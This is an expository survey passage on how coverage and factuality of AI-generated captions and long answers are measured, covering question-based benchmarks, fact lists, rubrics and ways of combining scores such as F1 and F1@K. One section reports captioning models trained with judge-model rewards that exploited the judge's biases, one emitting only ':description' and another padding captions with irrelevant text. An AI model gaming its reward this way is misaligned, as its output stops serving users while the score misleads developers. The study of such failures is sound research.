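| Rule for the 25 unsettled questions | Score |
| --- | --- |
| They count as wrong | 40% |
| The reader guesses at random | about 52% |
| They earn partial credit, as in CaptionQA | 55% |
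| They count as uncovered, and all 25 definite answers count as covered | 50% |

Reporting missing and wrong answers separately helps show whether a low score comes from omissions or errors. *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026) does this for about 8,000 questions on videos, each with four ordinary options and "Not Mentioned". Using GPT-4o's captions, GPT-5.6 answered 26.2% of the questions correctly, chose "Not Mentioned" for 71.3%, and got only about 2.5% wrong. The captions therefore usually left out the details that the questions asked about, but seldom misled the reader about them. Without this breakdown, the 26.2% could easily be mistaken for the result of guessing.

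The rule also determines whether a captioning model should mention a detail it isn't sure about. If unanswered questions count as wrong, a false detail scores no worse than a missing one, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Yang and colleagues designed their partial credit to favour captions that say less over captions that mislead. With four options, though, an omission earns only 0.30, so a model gains on average by stating any detail that has more than a 30% chance of being right. A caption that leads to 65 correct and 35 wrong answers gets the same score as one that leads to 50 correct answers and leaves 50 questions unanswered.

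Partial credit also raises the baseline score. An empty caption would score about 30% on four-option questions, so a CaptionQA score of 50% on those questions is only about 20 points better than having no caption.

### Guesses and the choice of reader

Some questions, such as what colour a fire engine is, have obvious answers even without a picture, so they are poor tests of a caption. To remove them automatically, Yang and colleagues give the language model Qwen2.5-72B each question ten times without the image or caption, shuffling the options each time. They discard the question if the model chooses the correct option noticeably more often than chance.

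This filter can't catch every lucky guess. The question about the ornaments might well pass, because without a caption nothing suggests Christmas baubles rather than candles. The answer becomes easy to guess only once the caption mentions Christmas. The caption arguably deserves some credit, since a human reader would make the same inference, but it hasn't described the ornaments, and the inference would be wrong in a room decorated with candles.

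The reader's behaviour also matters. Yang and colleagues compared four language models as readers, including GPT-5, for accuracy, speed, consistency and how often they declined to answer. They chose Qwen2.5-72B, which declined 92.6% of questions when it had no caption and picked an answer for the rest. GPT-5 did slightly better on this test and was slightly more accurate with captions, but it was about a hundred times slower. Qwen's accuracy varied by only 0.02 percentage points between runs, so repeated tests of the same captions should give nearly identical scores.

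Even a consistent reader can make systematic errors. A weak reader may miss an answer that is in the caption, while a strong one may infer details that the caption only suggests. Using the same reader for every caption makes the comparison between captioning models reasonably fair, but the absolute scores still depend on that reader. Huang and colleagues make the same point about CapProbe. Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare because Lee and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reader, Yang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B, and *RefCaptioner* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

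### Which questions get asked

The quality of a coverage score depends on the list of questions. Lee and colleagues' test gives a question about the main subject of a photograph the same weight as one about the texture of a table. Several questions can also depend on one fact. In one photo, mentioning the television helps answer both the question about the main focus and the one about the centre. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve this, because the two questions have different meanings. A caption can therefore gain several points from one phrase, while a detail that only one question covers adds a single point.

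Yang and colleagues try to base the questions on what people need from a caption. They divide their 657 images into ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. For each group, GPT-5 drafted a list of useful kinds of information and human experts revised it. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for every item on the list, such as the colour of an object or whether a table has headers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question from the image, and people reviewed the question if either model disagreed with the marked answer or flagged a problem. In samples of 50 questions per group, 86–88% were sound before this check and 95–100% after it. The final set has 33,027 questions, about 50 per image.

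The list of needs affects the average score because it determines which questions are asked. In the robot scenes, 45% of the questions are about perception and 25% about spatial context. In ordinary photographs, the largest category is attributes such as colour and material, at 28%. A captioning model that describes colours well and positions poorly would therefore score differently on the two groups, even if its captions were equally complete by another standard.

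CapProbe aims at a different weakness, the parts of a picture that nobody asks about. Huang and colleagues point out that a caption can do well on a limited set of questions and still have omissions or false statements among hundreds of other facts. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Two image-segmentation programs divide each picture into regions, including background such as sky and walls.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro describes each region under fixed headings, which include position, appearance, materials and interactions.
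3. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write multiple-choice questions from the image and this description.
4. A program removes duplicates, and people check the quality of the questions.

The 346 images have an average of 5.4 regions each, with about 14 questions per region. Grouping the questions by region can show whether a model regularly neglects the background, which a list of questions about the whole image might not reveal. But Huang and colleagues do not claim that the regions include every important object, and an object that the programs miss may get no questions.

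Models write most of the questions in all three benchmarks, which probably introduces another bias. If GPT-4o misses a small crack in a vase, it won't write a question about it, and a caption that mentions the crack gets no credit for it. People who check the questions can fix bad ones, but they are less likely to notice that one is missing. The benchmarks may also favour captioning models that pick out the same details as the model that wrote the questions.

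Adding more images wouldn't fix such a bias. Yang and colleagues found that a tenth of their images gave nearly the same ranking of models as the full set, with a correlation above 0.95. The ranking is therefore stable for this kind of question, but other questions might produce a different one.

### Longer captions and better models

Yang and colleagues tested 24 models with four prompts, which asked for a very short caption, a detailed description, a very long and detailed caption, or a description organised by the topics the questions cover. The table gives the scores of three models, but the lengths are averages over all 24.

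| Prompt | Words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very short | 22 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| Detailed | 356 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 66.0 |
| Very long | 510 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| List of topics | 650 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 62.9 |

Replacing a very short caption with a detailed one raises scores a great deal, but a further 150 words add very little. Telling the models which topics to cover produced the longest captions, yet usually lowered scores compared with the very long prompt. GPT-5's score fell from 89.8 to 83.2. In an example from Yang and colleagues, it filled in the list of topics like a form and gave much less information under each heading. Longer captions therefore don't guarantee coverage, even when the model knows what kinds of questions to expect.

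The researchers also had models answer the same questions directly from the images. This helps distinguish details a model can't see from those it sees but leaves out of its caption. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly from the images, about 9 points more than from its captions. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the gap was 32 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart with the images, but 17.2 points apart with the captions. A model can therefore be good at answering questions about a picture but poor at describing it. Lee and colleagues found the same with Idefics2-8B, which ranked in the middle of their eight models on ordinary visual questions but last on coverage.

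The loss also depends on the kind of image. For GPT-5, it was 5.0 points on shopping pages and 13.8 on robot scenes. Product names and prices are already text, which presumably makes them easier to put into a caption than the layout of a room. Some of the loss may come from the reader misunderstanding captions that contain the answer.

### Training a model on the questions

Question accuracy can also serve as a reward for training. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. For each image, the model writes several captions. A small language model without vision, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then answers multiple-choice questions from each caption. The reward for a caption is the reader's average accuracy over N sampled questions:

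**reward = (1 ÷ N) × Σ r(k)**

Here r(k) is 1 if the reader answers the k-th sampled question correctly and 0 otherwise. The program shuffles the options each time because the reader tends to prefer certain positions. Training makes captions with above-average rewards for their image more likely. Increasing N from 1 to 4 improved the results, but increasing it to 8 didn't improve them further.

A larger model wrote the training questions, and the researchers kept only those that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This left about 75,000 images. The filter removes questions that need no image, but it also removes any question too hard for the small model, so training may rarely reward that model for describing details it can't already recognise.

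For comparison, Xing and colleagues also trained the same model with rewards from two other models that judged captions directly. They then had a reader answer questions from 11 benchmarks using only the captions.

| Captioning model | Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No extra training | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Judgements by UnifiedReward | 38.4% |
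| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Judgements by Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Question accuracy | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No extra training | 48.3% |

With question accuracy as the reward, the small captioning model matched one 24 times its size. When the reward came from either of two judge models instead, the captioning model learned to exploit the judge's bias. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioning model eventually wrote only ":description". The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, and the captioning model padded its captions with text unrelated to the image.

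The test resembles the training because both score captions by how well they help a small Qwen model answer multiple-choice questions, so the captions might suit that model particularly well. But Xing and colleagues also used the captions to train other vision-language models, which is a more independent test. They kept the images in two existing datasets and replaced the captions with the trained model's. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 58.7 with one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other. These gains are smaller, but they suggest that the captions had become more useful in general.

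Training needs far fewer questions per image than measurement does. In an experiment with 20,000 images, training with one question per image raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 48.0%, and three questions raised it to 48.5%. This probably works because the model writes each caption without seeing the question, so it has to describe anything that might matter. Although one question is a poor measure of a single caption's coverage, the model can still learn to do this in general from 20,000 of them.

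Later papers have built on the method. *CapRL++* (2026) applies the same reward to video captions. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) trains captioning models differently but tests them with a fixed reader on CaptionQA and four other question sets.

The reward misses false statements that no question asks about. A caption that wrongly calls a frisbee blue loses reward only if a question asks about the frisbee's colour. Over many images, a model that invents details will sometimes lose reward, but it will also gain reward when a doubtful detail turns out to be right. Higher question accuracy is therefore good evidence that captions contain more useful information, but it doesn't show that a larger share of their statements is true.

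## How do lists of expected facts measure coverage?

Researchers can list the facts a text should contain instead of asking questions about it. A judge, usually a language model, marks each fact as covered or not covered, and coverage is the share of facts marked as covered.

Deciding what belongs on the list is the hard part. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) considers it practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts that an answer should contain. Some researchers use a target number of facts instead, but a number can't show which facts are missing. Others take their list from a source, such as retrieved documents or other people's answers, and the choice of source strongly affects the score.

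### Facts from retrieved documents

Jafari and colleagues build a new list for every prompt:

1. A search tool retrieves documents about the prompt, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for LongFact.
2. A language model extracts short facts from each passage.
3. A program groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group.
4. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the prompt) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
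5. A program ranks the facts by importance and keeps a fixed number of them, or all those above a threshold.
6. A model judges whether the text covers each remaining fact.

The judge may combine several claims from the text but may not use outside knowledge. It works from a list of extracted claims rather than the text itself, so a fact in the text counts as missing if the claim extractor omits it.

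Importance combines the two ratings, after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1:

**importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4**

The weights α and β are both 1 in the main setting, so importance runs from 0 to 2. There are two versions of recall, their name for coverage:

**plain recall = covered facts ÷ all facts on the list**

**weighted recall = total importance of covered facts ÷ total importance of all facts**

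The two can rank texts differently. Suppose the list for a biography of Marie Curie has five facts, with these made-up ratings:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She discovered radium with her husband | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She was born in Warsaw | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| She had a sister called Bronisława | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| She went cycling on her honeymoon | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

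A text with only the first two facts has a plain recall of 0.40 (2 ÷ 5) and a weighted recall of 0.64 (4 ÷ 6.25). A text with only the other three has a higher plain recall, 0.60, but a lower weighted recall, 0.36.

Existing factuality metrics are often insensitive to missing or false key information, according to *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025). Weighting addresses this problem, but the quality of the weights depends on the quality of the model's ratings. The relevance and salience ratings may also overlap heavily, because the prompt defines salience as how important a sentence is "for answering the query", which is close to the definition of relevance.

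The paper's tables give only plain recall. Each cell below shows precision, recall and F1, in percent. LongForm is the set of general writing prompts.

| Model | LongForm | LongFact | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7 / 5.3 / 5.3 | 35.9 / 30.3 / 28.2 | 8.0 / 5.0 / 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.7 / 8.5 / 8.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 / 27.4 | 14.0 / 9.9 / 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 / 4.4 / 4.2 | 36.5 / 34.7 / 30.7 | 6.3 / 3.0 / 3.0 |
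| Mistral-7B | 20.7 / 6.2 / 6.0 | 35.5 / 37.9 / 32.2 | 9.9 / 4.8 / 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4 / 7.2 / 8.6 | 38.6 / 42.6 / 36.8 | 13.3 / 9.1 / 8.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 24.5 / 8.3 / 8.2 | 28.6 / 44.4 / 30.4 | 14.1 / 10.9 / 9.4 |

(The paper's running text gives GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 44.4% on LongFact, but in the table that figure is Gemini's recall.)

The biography precision of 6% to 14% counts only claims supported by the documents retrieved for the prompt. There is no separate search for each claim, so a true claim fails if those documents don't mention it. The low precision therefore doesn't mean that about 90% of the claims were false. In all three sets of prompts, the largest group of claims was neither supported nor contradicted. Llama-3.1-8B's biographies also scored far lower against Wikipedia than against the web in Amatya and colleagues' test, which fits this explanation.

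The low recall may also be due as much to the lists as to the models. A biography list has only 11.4 facts on average, so even Gemini's recall of 10.9% amounts to little more than one fact per biography. The extraction prompt includes instructions to give specific facts and "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements, so an ordinary outline of someone's career could easily match few of the listed facts.

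Jafari and colleagues also measured recall on only the one or five most important facts, and concluded that models cover these better than the full list. Retrieval remains a weak point because an accurate biography could score close to zero on both precision and recall if the search returns a page about a different person with the same name.

### Facts from other answers

Liu and colleagues, who developed VeriFact, take their lists from other answers to the same prompt. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts. For 649 prompts that people had given to chatbots, four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B) wrote answers, and the list contains the facts from those answers that VeriFact found support for. The other 447 prompts are questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience and r/AskHistorians. Their lists come from human answers with more than 35 upvotes,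 and each question has an average of 2.8 such answers.

These lists are much longer than those of Jafari and colleagues, with about 71 facts from each model's answer and 64 from each human answer. The table shows recall for five of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Recall with lists from models | Recall with lists from Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 17.5% |
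| Mistral-123B | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o's precision differed much less between the two sets, at 85.1% and 80.7%. Its answers to the Reddit questions were still mostly accurate, but they rarely contained the facts that Reddit users mentioned. Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall to human answers being far more diverse than model answers. The two sets also contain different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

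Liu and colleagues warn that the lists from models may inflate the scores of the models that helped write them. GPT-4o supplied about a quarter of the facts on those lists and scores almost 16 points higher than Mistral-24B on them, but a point lower on the Reddit lists. Some of GPT-4o's lead may be real, but a list from models partly measures how closely an answer resembles what those models usually write.

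The benchmark detects answers that are accurate but unhelpful. One question asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B replied that English was widely spoken but had no official status at the federal level, without explaining why. The answer had a precision of 100%, but its recall was 33.7% because the list of expected facts included reasons such as concerns about discrimination.

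Liu and colleagues removed open-ended prompts, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could include every good answer. Removing these prompts makes the scores more meaningful but leaves out a common kind of question.

### Aspects instead of facts

A list can also contain broad aspects of a subject. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, give the example of a question about the health effects of coffee. An answer that covers only the benefits could be entirely true and still mislead the reader about the risks. Their framework, ICAT, splits an answer into claims, keeps those that a source supports, and matches them to the aspects:

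**coverage = aspects that at least one supported claim addresses ÷ all aspects**

False claims add nothing to the coverage score, so it depends on the checker as well as the answer. When Samarinas and colleagues replaced an old collection of web pages with live web search, GPT-4's factuality score rose from 34% to 75%, and its coverage score from 45% to 55%. Coverage probably rose less because one supported claim is enough to cover an aspect. For the same reason, ICAT can't distinguish a passing mention of the risks from a thorough account.

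The aspects can come from people or from a language model, which writes up to ten per question. For 50 questions, annotators marked which of the human-written aspects each answer covered. With the human-written list and web search, ICAT's scores correlated at 0.53 with the annotators' scores. With the model-written list, the correlation was only 0.06.

Samarinas and colleagues believe the model-written aspects were more complete. They may be right, but this test can't confirm it because the annotators judged the answers against the human-written list. The choice of list also affected the ranking. Llama-3-70B scored about the same as GPT-4 on the human-written aspects (55.6% vs. 55.1%) but lower on the model-written ones (48.6% vs. 54.1%).

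*Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* uses sub-questions in much the same way and divides them into core, background and follow-up questions. Three commercial answer engines, You.com, Perplexity AI and Bing Chat, covered core sub-questions more often than background or follow-up ones, but still missed about half of the core ones.

### Facts from a reference text

If a good answer already exists, its facts can serve as the list. The main difficulty is then recognising the same fact in different words. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates this with a question about European film directors. The existing answer names Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman, while the new answer calls Fellini "Il Maestro" and mentions only a "Bergman Jr." A program that compares names would miss Fellini and could wrongly accept "Bergman Jr." as Ingmar Bergman.

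LongRecall splits both texts into facts of similar size and then looks for each reference fact in two rounds:

1. A program finds facts in the new answer with similar wording, and a language model checks whether they imply the reference fact, alone or together.
2. If they don't, the program looks for facts with a similar meaning, and the model checks again.

A reference fact that fails both rounds counts as missing. The researchers compared this two-round method with a word-matching program and with a model given both lists in a single prompt and told to match them. They used QAMPARI and RoMQA, whose answers are lists of names with evidence, and ExpertQA, whose answers are paragraphs. The table shows each method's F1 score, from 0 to 1, for identifying correct matches.

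| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The single prompt often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the new answer. On RoMQA, it found 85% of the true matches, but only 23% of the matches it reported were correct. It therefore reported nearly four times the true number of matches, which would make coverage look far too high. LongRecall with Qwen undercounted matches on ExpertQA. It found 44% of the true matches, and about 74% of the matches it reported were correct, so its total was only about 60% of the true number.

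The matches treated as correct come from another model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose labels agreed closely with the researchers' own in a smaller test. The remaining disagreements show that "covered" isn't a precise term. For example, one reference fact placed the town of Pittston in Luzerne County, and the new answer described its location correctly without naming the county. The researchers counted this as a match, but the models didn't.

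Other researchers specify in the judge's instructions how explicitly the text must state a fact. Jafari and colleagues accept a fact that the text clearly implies. *AFCS* (2026), which checks how many facts from a Wikipedia article remain after a model rewrites it, requires the text to state the exact value. If a biography mentions that a woman died on her 80th birthday in 1990, Jafari and colleagues' judge should accept that she was born in 1910, while the *AFCS* judge should reject it.

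### Lists with structure

In a plain list, every fact is individually required, which doesn't suit many questions. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. For an account of how something is made, the order of the steps matters too. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduces GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta AI meant to capture such differences. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses.

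Each question has a rubric on two levels. The upper level describes a good answer using five types of item:

- **Simple knowledge** is a single fact.
- **A strict list** is a set in which every item is required.
- **A flexible list** is a set from which the answer must include enough items.
- **A process** is a series of steps in order.
- **A relationship** is a connection or contrast between things.

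Every item is also labeled "answer-critical", "valuable" or "context", depending on its importance. Fixed rules then turn the items into simple checks, which form the lower level. For an answer-critical flexible list of seven dishes, the rules produce one answer-critical check, that the answer names at least two of the seven, and seven valuable checks, one for each dish. An answer with two dishes therefore meets the basic requirement, and further dishes earn extra credit. A process gets a check for each step and at least one for the order of the steps.

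A language model judges whether an answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of these verdicts, the score for one level of importance is:

**score = (M + 0.5 × P − 2 × C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2 × C)**

GAMUT's final score gives answer-critical checks a weight of 0.6, valuable ones 0.3 and context 0.1. If an answer meets four of six checks, partly meets one and misses one, it scores 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. If it contradicts the last check instead of missing it, the score falls to 2.5 ÷ 7, or 0.36. GAMUT therefore combines coverage with a heavy penalty for errors, unlike a list that marks facts only as covered or not covered.

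At publication, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, so its answers were incomplete far more often than they were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1%, with fewer contradictions (2.6%) but more omissions (38.6%).

Models miss some points because they don't recognise the object in the photograph. When the researchers rewrote the questions to name the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%. The gain ranged from 6.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22.3 for GPT-4o, although the researchers describe it as roughly constant across models. GPT-4o's gain moved it ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

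Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, and it had drafted the questions and rubrics. To check whether the choice of judge affected the results, the researchers repeated the evaluation with Claude Opus 4.8, which gave the same ranking and scores within 1.8 points. But both judges used the same rubrics, so if Gemini's drafts favour the kinds of facts that Gemini models tend to mention, every judge will reward those models for it. The drafts drew on web searches, and human experts revised them, which should reduce this bias. Still, FactRBench's results are a reason to take it seriously, and Gemini models hold the top two places.

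### Facts and questions compared

Fact lists and question sets can score the same text differently. For example, a list might include the fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, while a question set might include "Where was Marie Curie born?" with Warsaw, Kraków, Paris and Vienna as options.

| Wording in the biography | Fact list | Question set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She was born in Warsaw" | Covered | Right answer |
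| "She went to school in Warsaw" | Not covered | Probably the right answer, because no other option appears in the text |
| "She was born in Kraków" | Not covered | Wrong answer |
| No mention of her early life | Not covered | No answer, or the right one by guessing or from memory |

A fact list is less vulnerable to hints and lucky guesses than a question set. Duplicates in the list can also be merged so that each fact counts once, while several questions may depend on the same fact. A question set can distinguish a false statement from a missing one if the reader is allowed to decline to answer, whereas most fact lists treat them alike. Neither method counts a detail that nobody thought to include, such as that Curie's notebooks are still radioactive.

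Dejl and colleagues compared three methods on the same answers and background documents. One split everything into facts and compared them in pairs, another compared answers to questions, and a third asked a model in a single prompt to list what was covered and what was missing. They then checked 50 results from each method by hand. The fact-based method was fully correct in 48% of cases, the question-based one in 66% and the single prompt in 88%. They think the fact-based method did worst because it judged each pair of facts without the surrounding text.

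Dejl and colleagues' single prompt succeeded and Ardestani and colleagues' did badly, but the two prompts had different tasks. Ardestani's had to link every reference fact to particular facts in the new answer, and RoMQA's questions average 108 correct answers each. Dejl and colleagues found that their prompt also had trouble with long documents, where it sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words. Its accuracy also varied more with the choice of model than the question-based method's did.

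Even two fairly reliable methods can give different scores. Dejl and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 500 questions from Reddit, using three web pages for each. Its average coverage was 71% with the question-based method and 83% with the single prompt, probably because the question-based method checked more and finer details.

The differences can be much larger when the lists differ. Suppose a two-line biography mentions only that Marie Curie discovered radium with her husband and won two Nobel Prizes.

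| Expected content | Covered | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two most important facts | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Four aspects: research, awards, family and early life | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The five facts in the earlier example | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 200 facts from a long encyclopaedia article | 2 of 200 | 1% |

The right list depends on what the text is for. The first list suits a caption under a portrait, while the last would suit a replacement for the encyclopaedia article. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the list. A model that scores 40% on one list isn't necessarily less thorough than one that scores 75% on another.

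## How should the two scores be combined?

Factuality and coverage are easiest to interpret as two separate numbers, but a developer who wants to rank several systems, or train one, usually needs a single number. The formula that combines the two scores determines how many false claims are acceptable for a given gain in detail.

### Eight captioning models, ranked three ways

In their comparison of eight captioning models, Lee and colleagues average three scores: factuality, coverage and CLAIR, which is GPT-4o's overall quality score. The last two columns of the table combine only factuality and coverage.

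| Model | Factuality | Coverage | Average with CLAIR | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 78.6 | 52.6 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 63.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 67.6 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.9 | 43.6 | 61.9 | 56.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 62.8 | 43.0 | 56.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 58.5 | 42.2 | 54.8 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 85.2 | 13.4 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 23.2 |
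| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 56.3 | 30.5 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 39.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 44.4 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 37.4 | 36.0 |

In 20 of the 28 pairs of models, one model scores higher on both factuality and coverage, so no sensible formula for combining the scores could reverse their order. Seven of the other eight pairs include Idefics2, and the eighth is InternVL and MiniCPM.

Idefics2 comes sixth on Lee and colleagues' average, and sixth again without CLAIR. On the harmonic mean it comes last, well behind InstructBLIP, even though fewer than half of InstructBLIP's propositions passed the check:

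**Idefics2: 2 × 85.2 × 13.4 ÷ (85.2 + 13.4) = 23.2**

**InstructBLIP: 2 × 44.4 × 30.3 ÷ (44.4 + 30.3) = 36.0**

A one-point gain in factuality raises an arithmetic mean as much as a one-point gain in coverage. With a harmonic mean, a small gain in coverage raises the score (factuality ÷ coverage)² times as much as an equal gain in factuality, or about 2.2 times as much for GPT-4V and 40 times as much for Idefics2. Even perfect factuality would raise Idefics2's harmonic mean only from 23.2 to 23.6.

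Another weakness of the arithmetic mean is that it depends on how hard the two tests are. If the coverage questions had been harder and every model had scored half as much on them, Idefics2 would have come second on the arithmetic mean but still last on the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean doesn't make the two scales equivalent either. Correct human captions scored only 62.8 for factuality in Lee and colleagues' test, so 70 for factuality and 70 for coverage aren't equally good results.

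The choice of mean can also change which method scores higher. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of improving LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions. Their own system, CapMAS, reached 63.4 for factuality and 33.1 for coverage, while SPARC, which changes how the model generates text, reached 50.2 and 44.9. CapMAS is slightly ahead on the arithmetic mean (48.3 to 47.6), but SPARC is clearly ahead on the harmonic mean (47.4 to 43.5).

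### When a doubtful claim raises F1

A model that isn't sure about a detail can either state it or leave it out. If its goal is a high F1, there is an exact rule for which to choose. Suppose a text makes n claims, and S of them are true and match different items on a list of D expected details. Factuality is S ÷ n, coverage is S ÷ D, and their harmonic mean simplifies to:

**F1 = 2S ÷ (n + D)**

One more claim adds 1 to n. With probability p, it is true and matches a detail that the text hasn't yet mentioned, which also adds 1 to S. The expected F1 is then 2(S + p) ÷ (n + 1 + D), which is higher than before if:

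**p > S ÷ (n + D) = F1 ÷ 2**

A claim is therefore worth adding if its chance of being true exceeds half the current F1. The caption in the running example, with 14 true claims out of 20, has an F1 of 0.70, so the threshold is 0.35. Suppose the model adds ten more claims, each with a 40% chance of being true. On average, four will be true and six false. This doubles the number of false claims to 12 and lowers factuality from 0.70 to 0.60. But coverage rises from 0.70 to 0.90, which is enough to raise F1 to 0.72.

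F1 can't exceed 1, so the break-even point can't exceed 0.5. It is lowest for texts with the lowest F1. At an F1 of 0.10, adding a claim with a 6% chance of being true raises the expected F1. This rule applies only to details on the list, because a true detail that isn't on the list adds to n but not to S, which lowers F1.

This suits some uses. If captions serve as an index for finding photographs, a missing word can keep the right picture out of the results, while a wrong word adds a picture the user can quickly skip. An editor who will check every line may also prefer a draft with too much in it. But a blind person relying on a caption or a patient reading about a drug can't tell which claims were the 40% guesses.

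One alternative is F-beta, which lets the evaluator choose the weights:

**F-beta = (1 + β²) × factuality × coverage ÷ (β² × factuality + coverage)**

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage, and a β below 1 gives more weight to factuality. By the same algebra, the break-even point is S ÷ (n + β²D). For the running example, that is 0.14 with β = 2, 0.35 with β = 1 (the ordinary F1) and 0.56 with β = 0.5. However small β is, the break-even point never rises above the text's current factuality, here 0.70. F-beta therefore can't set a high threshold for an inaccurate text. If only 20% of a text's claims are true, adding any expected detail with more than a 20% chance of being true raises the score.

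One way to combine the scores is to set a fixed error limit. The evaluator rejects every system whose share of false claims is above the limit and picks the one with the highest coverage from the rest. With a limit of 25%, only GPT-4V and Idefics2 remain of the eight captioning models, and GPT-4V has the higher coverage. With a limit of 20%, only Idefics2 remains, so it is chosen despite having the lowest harmonic mean of the eight. A limit makes most sense when an error does the same harm however informative the rest of the text is. Its weakness is that a checker's mistakes can easily push a system from one side of the limit to the other.

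### F1@K

For evaluations without a list of expected facts, Jerry Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, replaced the list with a target number of supported claims, K. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, give the formulas, where P is factuality and S is the number of supported claims:

**recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K**

**F1@K = 2 × P × (recall at K) ÷ (P + recall at K), or 0 if S is 0**

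Two made-up answers show how much K matters:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factuality | F1@20 | F1@60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Long | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The short answer scores higher if 20 facts are enough, and the long one scores higher if the reader wants 60. K also determines which doubtful claims are worth adding. Until an answer has K supported claims, the half-F1 rule applies. After that, recall can't rise any further, so another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim. For the long answer, the break-even probability is 0.30 with K = 60 and 0.75 with K = 20, so adding a claim with a 50% chance of being true would raise the expected score with K = 60 and lower it with K = 20.

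Twenty trivial facts are enough for full recall at K = 20, and K can be far from the number of claims models write. FactAlign, a training method for factuality, uses K = 100. When Amatya and colleagues tested its released model, the answers contained about 45 claims each. An answer of that length would get an F1@100 of only 0.62 if every claim were correct.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of claims. This common choice makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses with medians from five pools of models, K for biographies ranged from 5 to 29. The lowest value came from a pool of twelve models that included five variants of FAITH, the training method that had reduced answers to about one word.

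| Model | F1@5 | F1@14 | F1@20 | F1@23 | F1@29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |
| Untrained model | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.353 | 0.326 |
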